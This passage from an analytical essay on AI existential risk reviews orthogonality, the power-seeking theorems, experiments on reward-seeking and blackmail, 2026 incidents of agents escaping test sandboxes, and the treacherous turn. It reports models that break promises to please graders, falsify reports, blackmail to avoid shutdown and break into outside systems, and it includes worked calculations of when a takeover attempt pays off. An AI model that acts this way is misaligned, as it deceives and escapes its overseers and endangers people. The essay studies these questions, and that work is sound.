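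Using one superintelligence to defend against another doesn't guarantee safety. The defending system has to recognize the attack in time, and some attacks take far fewer resources than the defences against them. Systems trained by similar methods may also share faults. Nielsen thinks a world with several superintelligences could itself be disastrous, because their owners would have conflicting aims and the institutions needed to manage those conflicts barely exist.

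### The RAND study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

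They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be catastrophic, but the blasts could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an attacker would also have to find and kill the survivors. By then, most of the people who keep power stations and data centres running would be dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team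 could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which the team called a true extinction threat. Organizing manufacturing on that scale without international monitors noticing would be difficult, and the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in doing so.

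They derived four conditions from these cases. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers were gone. They concluded that the attempt would fail unless all four were met. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could create a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report said that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

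The study is good evidence that killing everyone directly is very hard. It looks mostly at one method at a time, though it acknowledges that an attacker might combine several and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. It also covers only extinction. The four conditions don't all apply to permanent disempowerment, because a system that wanted to rule would not need to kill the people who maintained it.

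The main reply in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) is that conquerors seldom kill the whole population. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. The paper argues that once an AI had similar control over humanity, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else. This reply identifies a real gap in the RAND study, but the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could occupy their country, and an AI would lack such an army. The occupation ended five years later because Germany had powerful enemies.

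### Dependence on people

Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist, and three co-authors, including Agüera y Arcas, reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. Their essay in the magazine Noema, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, looks at how extinctions have happened in the past. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is believed to have helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants. They say that when one species does destroy another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment.

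Skeptics argue that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because they provide its energy, chips and networks, just as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It could treat people as superfluous only if machines ran the entire supply chain, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major stage would give people a chance to see the danger growing and step in.

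This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by a system that wants to survive. Robots that pack car parts on one production line are far from being able to run a mine or a chip factory. But dependence gives a hostile system a reason to wait, and the protection ends if automation is ever completed. The argument is also weaker against disempowerment, because rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. The Devonian example also supports the other side. The plants harmed animals without hostility or a plan, and an expanding economy run by machines might similarly damage the conditions people need without anyone intending it.

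### Copies, helpers and handing over control

Defenders say that comparing a superintelligence to one brilliant person understates its advantages. Nielsen suggests that anyone who can build one such mind can run a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human. Together they would do a billion years of human thinking every year, more than a hundred times the working hours of all the world's researchers. The copies would share skills without years of education. If they also shared goals, they would have less reason to betray one another than human conspirators do. However, they would need an enormous number of chips, and they might share weaknesses, so a test that caught one copy could catch the others.

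Copies of an AI still can't do physical work themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people, or manipulate them through the media. Most helpers would not need to know the purpose of their work, and some might help knowingly. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and tried to bring about an apocalypse. According to one historian he quotes, police found enough nerve agent to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its history shows that an AI could probably find willing helpers, but also that much can go wrong between having a weapon and using it on a large scale. Superhuman planning would prevent some of those failures, but others came from the physical difficulty of the task.

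An AI would not need to seize control if people gave it control. Stock markets already run on trading algorithms, which contributed to a crash in 2010 that wiped out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. Nielsen uses these cases to answer people who think humans would never delegate so much to machines. He expects AI to be hard to switch off, as large social media platforms are, because businesses and powerful people come to depend on it. An expert response in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) allows for both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of power.

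The gradual version avoids most objections to Bostrom's route. It needs no secret weapon, no singleton and no lead over rivals, since competition between companies or armies would push each of them to delegate more to AI. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent it either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people and organizations will remain in charge, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Their reply holds only if the supervisors can still understand and overrule the systems they supervise. If they merely approve recommendations they can't evaluate, control has in practice already passed to the machines.

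### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI would escape human control. He sees the basic danger as the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it. He draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of destroying civilization. A superintelligence that sped up science could find such a "recipe for ruin" centuries sooner. Safeguards in one company's product would not help much if a government, an army or a cult could build a version without them.

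If Nielsen is right, showing that rogue AI is implausible answers only part of the case for existential risk. But his argument depends on what people will do to one another rather than on machines overpowering humanity, and this claim needs its own evidence. Nielsen accepts that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. The RAND study suggests that even very destructive technologies would not cause extinction in most cases. Institutions also respond to some dangers early. For example, biologists working towards one potentially catastrophic kind of organism publicly abandoned the research after recognizing the risk. Nielsen worries that AI will produce dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can deal with them.

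### The cryptography findings

Discoveries in December 2026 gave some indication of how much power thought alone can confer. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

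The mathematics required no laboratory, robot or human accomplice. Yet the results concerned systems used worldwide, because a weakness in an algorithm affects everyone who uses it. Cryptography keeps messages private and also verifies that instructions and software updates are genuine, so a sufficiently serious break could give an attacker influence over physical machines. These results are the best evidence so far for the hacking superpower on Bostrom's list, and they fit his view better than the view that AI is a tool that gains power only as fast as organizations adopt it.

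Both companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) reports that the work did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. A mathematical weakness can be far from a practical attack. An attacker with a practical method would still need access to the right data or machines, and would then have difficulty turning that access into control.

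Two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports LeCun's expectation that rivals will have comparable systems. Both disclosed them and sped up their own switch to the newer standards, which they now plan for the first half of 2027. That is a good response, but the switch will take months even at two of the most capable technology companies, and the rest of the internet will probably take longer. Slow adoption helps the attacker here, because the old algorithms stay in use after someone has found the weakness. A system that made the same discovery and kept it secret would have had even more time to exploit it.

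### Thorstad's three burdens

Someone who doesn't assume a fast takeoff can still argue for existential risk, but Thorstad identifies three extra burdens they would face. They would have to explain how AI could form a singleton when rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. They would also have to show that AI without Bostrom's superpowers could cause an existential catastrophe. Finally, they would have to explain why people should act now against a more distant threat, when today's safety research may not apply to future systems and later generations may be richer and better informed.

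Arguing that the problem is urgent has become much easier since Thorstad wrote in 2024. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. Even someone who expects no intelligence explosion would now find it hard to justify leaving the problem to a later generation.

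It is still hard to explain how one AI could form a singleton, and the two separate discoveries in cryptography make it look harder. But a defender of the case for existential risk can give up the assumption of a singleton as well as that of a fast takeoff. Many competing systems could together displace people, just as many companies can ruin a fishery that none of them controls. The defender then has to explain why none of those systems, or the people who own them, would protect human interests effectively.

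The hardest claim to establish is still that AI could cause an existential catastrophe with abilities more ordinary than superpowers. Thorstad's example of such an argument is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which relies on hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. AI's hacking ability is no longer speculative, since by Williams's account AI systems found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 alone. But a system that can break into computers can't necessarily defeat governments, and the RAND study shows that many further obstacles stand between a disaster and extinction. Gradual disempowerment avoids many of those obstacles, but its defenders have to show that people would be unable to take back control. "AI 2027" describes a takeover in detail but doesn't show that each stage would succeed against people trying to stop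 it.

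## Whether its goals would conflict with human survival

One of RAND's four conditions for extinction was that the AI has the objective of causing it. Few people who fear superintelligence expect anyone to build that objective in. They expect a machine to pursue some other goal, with people in the way because they use resources it needs or might switch it off. This combines two claims from Bostrom's 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about what it would do to achieve them.

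### What orthogonality implies

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and still want only to make as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

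If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence whether it will be kind or dangerous. An intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but the machines people build may still mostly have the goals their designers choose.

Some defenders of the risk argument say that a machine's goals would probably, not just possibly, conflict with human survival, because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with it. That would follow if developers drew goals at random, but they train models on human writing and correct behaviour they dislike. Similarly, most buildings stand even though most possible arrangements of steel and glass would collapse. This argument therefore works only if training controls goals badly, which researchers would have to test by experiment.

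### Whether greater reason would bring better morals

Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If he was right, a sufficiently rational machine would see that it must not treat people as mere means, and would act accordingly. David Hume held that reason only serves desires and can't supply them. Chalmers presents the disagreement over a superintelligence's values as a version of this dispute, which philosophers have not settled.

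Bostrom tries to avoid settling whether there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. Even if there are, he argues, a machine might lack part of what full rationality requires and still excel at means-ends reasoning, which is enough to make it dangerous. This reply protects the orthogonality thesis, but partly by defining intelligence narrowly. A Kantian can answer that means-ends and moral reasoning occur together in practice, at least in a machine that learned both from people. The danger would also depend on which morality the machine discovered. A machine that concluded it should maximize total happiness might decide that other minds would use humanity's resources better.

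In their 2022 paper *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for the risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will escape human control relies on general intelligence, the broad ability people have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. Orthogonality relies on the narrow definition, instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between premises, and if it doesn't, they think at least one premise is false.

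The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in reply to an early version of the paper that the standard argument survives. The objection has two problems. First, the skills a takeover would require (planning, persuasion, hacking and invention) are all instrumental. Müller himself, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour "conducive to reaching goals". Second, thinking about a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. A smoker can accept every argument against smoking and still smoke. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that a machine able to question anything could also question its goals, so defenders of the standard argument can't just assume that bad goals would stay unchanged.

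### Survival as a means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and preserve their goals, unless their designers took special precautions. For example, a robot that only plays chess would resist being switched off because it couldn't win games while off. Bostrom generalizes this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

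Pinker's best-known objection is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He argues that humans have both because they evolved through competition by natural selection, but that an engineered system would have no reason to want power. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." LeCun has made a similar argument.

Pinker is right about where the human drive to dominate came from, and his sentence comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis. But Omohundro's chess robot has no drive to dominate and still resists being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". A desire for self-preservation can come from planning for almost any other goal, as well as from evolution.

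Still, Russell's example doesn't show how strong the robot's reason to avoid being switched off is. That reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, and the robot might also have reasons to allow shutdown, such as an instruction to stop when told. Several writers have tried to answer mathematically the harder question of whether a wide range of goals would make an agent fight for its survival.

### The power-seeking theorems

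Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to outcome A, or keep running, which lets it choose later between outcomes B and C. Of the six ways to rank these outcomes, two put A first and four put B or C first. An agent that chooses its highest-ranked outcome will therefore keep running under four of the six rankings. If running lets it choose among 99 outcomes instead of two, it will keep running under 99% of the possible rankings.

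Every goal that favours shutdown ranks outcome A first. Swapping A with B in that ranking gives a goal that favours running, and so does swapping A with C. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has two counterparts that favour running.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They measured a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. For example, if every outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one outcome has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice of two has a power of 2/3.

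"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves less than its title suggests. An appendix gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be the best one. The general tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the options, and it doesn't cover every way of becoming more powerful.

The proofs also assumed an agent that always finds the best policy, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes that assumption. Its result requires only that someone could redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing its settings, and that the agent's choices depend on how much it expects to value those outcomes. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies the mathematics to trained systems,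 states that the prediction holds only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A model can score well in training without pursuing reward.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence in a similar way in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices instrumental rationality would favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's current desires, and that allow more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

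A larger tree shows how a bias can be real and still make little difference. Suppose an agent has ten actions. Nine lead to one outcome each, and the tenth leads to a choice among three. If the agent's ranking of the twelve outcomes is random, the tenth action is three times as likely to be best as any other, but the agent still takes one of the other nine 75% of the time.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, Thorstad criticizes the whole approach, arguing that the leading theorems face five challenges. The most obvious gap is that an agent can keep its options open without disempowering humanity, as people do when they save money or learn a second language. The symmetry argument also treats outcomes as unrelated, although B and C might both require the agent to lock its operators out. An agent that objected to locking them out would rank both outcomes low, so counting rankings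 would not predict what it would do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it often predicts little, because ranking an agent's options by power can require knowing what the agent wants. Whether a billion dollars or a seat in parliament gives more power, for instance, depends on the project. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the small tree, for example, if the agent can choose among A, B and C by staying on, no ranking of the outcomes gives it a reason to accept being switched off.

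That exception matters because an agent close to absolute power is the kind that people who take the risk seriously worry about. The theorems give little reason to expect today's systems to try to seize power, but rather more reason to worry about a system that could expect to succeed.

### From useful to worth the cost

An agent may not think power is worth what it would have to sacrifice, even when power would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. Goal Realization is the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. Agents have many goals and are often unwilling to sacrifice all the others for one. More money would help most people achieve most of their aims, but most people don't rob banks. To argue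 that power-seeking would lead to existential catastrophe, a defender of Bostrom's thesis has to show that the agent would be willing to completely disempower humanity to gain power.

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation with people at *u*. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than *u*. A system that already gets 90% of what it wants through cooperation needs a better than 90% chance of success, while one that gets 20% will make the attempt with a 25% chance. As the chance of success approaches certainty, every system with *u* below 1 will make the attempt, as Tarsney's exception suggests. If the system cares about people, however, a successful takeover is worth less to it than cooperation, so it won't attempt one however likely it is to succeed.

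Mathematics can't supply the value of *u* or say whether the system cares about people. Those depend on what training produces.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the results. Developers intend the model to learn the task, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like the intended one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

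In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) developed a way to test whether a model sides with its grader when another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the other authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy follows the grader's preference as described in its own documents, the model is siding with the grader.

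They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Most of the tests used trivial choices of programming style with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average influence on the model's choices grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the rival authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

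They then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

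| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal, as one would expect if the model already treated finishing the task as the way to score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

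These results bear on another of Pinker's arguments, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would hardly wreck it by misunderstanding its instructions. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs, but one clear case is enough to show that a model can understand what its developers want and still not do it.

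The rise was clear in only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed in the others. To check the method, the team also trained models to please a known authority, and the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it can't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

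Other companies' models do show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding of internal traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the prompt didn't mention grading.

Reward-seeking is still quite different from the goals in the five-step argument. A model whose goal is a high score on its current task would gain little from ruling the world in ten years. The danger is greater if its goal is to keep scoring highly indefinitely, or if it satisfies graders only to protect some other goal. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same behaviour while a grader is watching.

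### Why some traits spread in training

If reinforcement learning sometimes produces reward-seekers, developers need to know under what conditions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

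Suppose a training run lasts 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 1,000 times, and so can a habit of working out what the grader wants. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn reward only ten times, while the habit can still earn it 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar result, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end even when it is very rare at the start.

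Developers usually correct a bad shortcut by adding training tasks on which it fails. This is harder with reward-seeking, which can work on any graded task. Sincerely trying to do what the developers want also works wherever the grader rewards it. Varied training favours general strategies over narrow ones, whether the general ones are good or bad. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over sincerity only where the grader makes mistakes, so better graders should help, although no grader is perfect.

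Developers may not notice the shortcuts either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases the models' ordinary scores stayed the same or improved while they used the shortcut more often.

### Teaching a model why

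The most encouraging evidence for critics concerns how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, since some models reasoned that they couldn't serve their assigned goal if they were decommissioned.

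In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour mostly to gaps in its safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary conversations. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about how AIs act from the internet, including a lot of science fiction. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

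They compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials averaged over three dilemmas.

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.
- Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.
- Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked just as well with a small fraction of the data, although the AI in these conversations faces no temptation itself.

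In the last case, most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

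Training on advice about other people's problems changed how the model acted on its own, which suggests that it had learned something more general than particular answers or a list of forbidden actions. These findings also fit poorly with the idea that goals come out of training more or less at random. However, training directly on copies of the test improved the test results without improving broader audits, so a developer could easily raise the test score without fixing the problem.

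Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, and they say that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model will score well on alignment tests if it expects graders to reward good behaviour. A low rate of blackmail therefore can't by itself show whether a model is decent or has recognized the test. Kutasov and colleagues removed one source of this problem by using models pretrained before anyone had published the blackmail scenario, but a model can still suspect that it is being tested when the scenario is new to it.

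In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, the writer evhub calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, the argument expanded to include incidents that affected systems outside the laboratory. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the best-known one. In July, during a test of hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated, an OpenAI agent left the test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what the underlying models could do. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during internal security tests.

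*Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes the two common interpretations of the incidents, which are that the companies' network security and testing practices were careless or that their models are close to slipping out of control. Zack Korman, who works in computer security, considers the incidents ordinary security failures. He thinks someone built a test environment that didn't contain what was inside it, and that the proper response is better isolation, access controls and monitoring.

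Much supports this reading. The agents' job was to break into computers, and the companies had loosened restraints that might have kept the agents from going too far. Human security testers also stray outside the systems they have permission to attack. Brinsa's account gives no sign that the models wanted freedom or meant to harm anyone, and he says they had not developed a political agenda.

Alexander Meinke, who worked on the reward-seeking study, also sees a problem with goals. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he argues that developers had surely never rewarded a model for breaking into Hugging Face. On his account, the models were seeking a high score and worked out that the break-in would help, so they did it. He contrasts this with a game-playing program that learned to spin its boat in circles because that earned points. The program had no concept of reward and only repeated what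 had earned points before, so nobody would expect it to invent a new way of cheating in a different game.

The two readings can both be right because they answer different questions. Poor isolation explains why an agent was able to get out, but not why it tried. If Meinke is right about the motive, the incidents are a modest real-world example of instrumental convergence, in which a system with a limited goal gained unauthorised access to computers because the access was useful. However, he inferred the motive from the models' behaviour and from other research. An agent that had simply learned to keep attacking whatever it could reach might have done much the same.

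Neither reading requires a lasting hostile goal. Bronson Schoen, another Apollo researcher, doubts that the incidents show models plotting over long periods, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval. But he adds that a model with its own long-term goal could look exactly like one only trying to pass a test, and that this ambiguity will matter more as companies train models on much longer tasks.

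## Whether people could detect and correct the danger in time

If a model with a hostile long-term goal can look exactly like one trying to pass a test, developers will sometimes misjudge their models. Those errors would be tolerable if developers could correct them afterwards, which is how engineers have made most technologies safe. The last step of the five-step argument is that this method would fail with superintelligence.

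### The argument from gradual correction

Pinker thinks people can detect and correct dangers in AI as they do in other technologies. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he says that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He considers the usual disaster stories self-refuting because they involve people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) adds evidence from the history of accidents. In the early twentieth century, Western societies tolerated very high rates of accidental death at work, at home and in transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve rules and designs, and death rates fell by more than 95% from their peaks.

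In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares Yudkowsky's scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and flying a thousand people across the ocean in it without a test. He says that nobody would be so stupid, and that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. Airlines also have a commercial incentive to fix faults, since an airline whose planes crash loses customers.

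This is a good argument about faults that people notice and survive. However, TIME's editors pointed out in a note on LeCun's remarks that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. The death rates Pinker cites fell because people had accidents to learn from. Customers also punish only the faults they can see, so a model that pleased them while concealing a dangerous goal would sell well.

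*Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes a more extreme version of the argument, which claims that at worst nobody will find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody will deploy them. One commenter replies that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". Stopping requires measurements that reveal the danger and institutions that can slow development.

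### Checkpoints for intervention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to make several decisions:

- whether to build it at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
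- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down once it looks dangerous

Each decision is an opportunity to intervene, so people can prevent the catastrophe. Pinker imagines a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" and says the way to deal with it is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

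Swoboda and colleagues find the argument unconvincing for every checkpoint after someone builds a superintelligence. A system that plans and persuades better than any person could get resources by trading, deception or hacking, and it would prepare for attempts to shut it down. They consider the decision whether to build one a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system before finishing it, and everyone able to build one would have to hold back. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. Tools for examining a model's internals can also produce "interpretability illusions", which are plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

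They judge the later checkpoints too quickly. They infer from the definition of superintelligence that it would find a way to stop depending on people, but being outstanding at planning doesn't give it chip factories or robots. They also divide the future into before and after superintelligence, which leaves out the intermediate systems that a slow takeoff would produce.

A simpler weakness of the argument is that it concludes only that people *could* prevent the catastrophe, which those who fear superintelligence also believe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from MIRI that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Its advice, like Pinker's, is "Don't build one," but unlike Pinker, it predicts that companies will build a superintelligence anyway without such a policy.

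### The treacherous turn

Bostrom doubts that people would see the danger coming, mainly because of the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If the system has a goal its developers would not approve of, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out, then behaving well is the best way to protect that goal while it is weak. It loses that reason to behave well once nobody can stop it. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI first gives the world cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, so its record looks best just before the disaster.

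Waiting makes sense for a misaligned system only if it expects its goal to survive until a better opportunity comes. Suppose a takeover would have a 5% chance of success now and a 90% chance in two years, and the system cares only about whether it succeeds. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it, or a successor with the same goal, will still be running by then, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success. If it puts that chance at 4%, waiting gives it only a 3.6% chance, so it does better to try now. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so some misaligned systems would have reason to act early, and they would probably fail and give people a warning.

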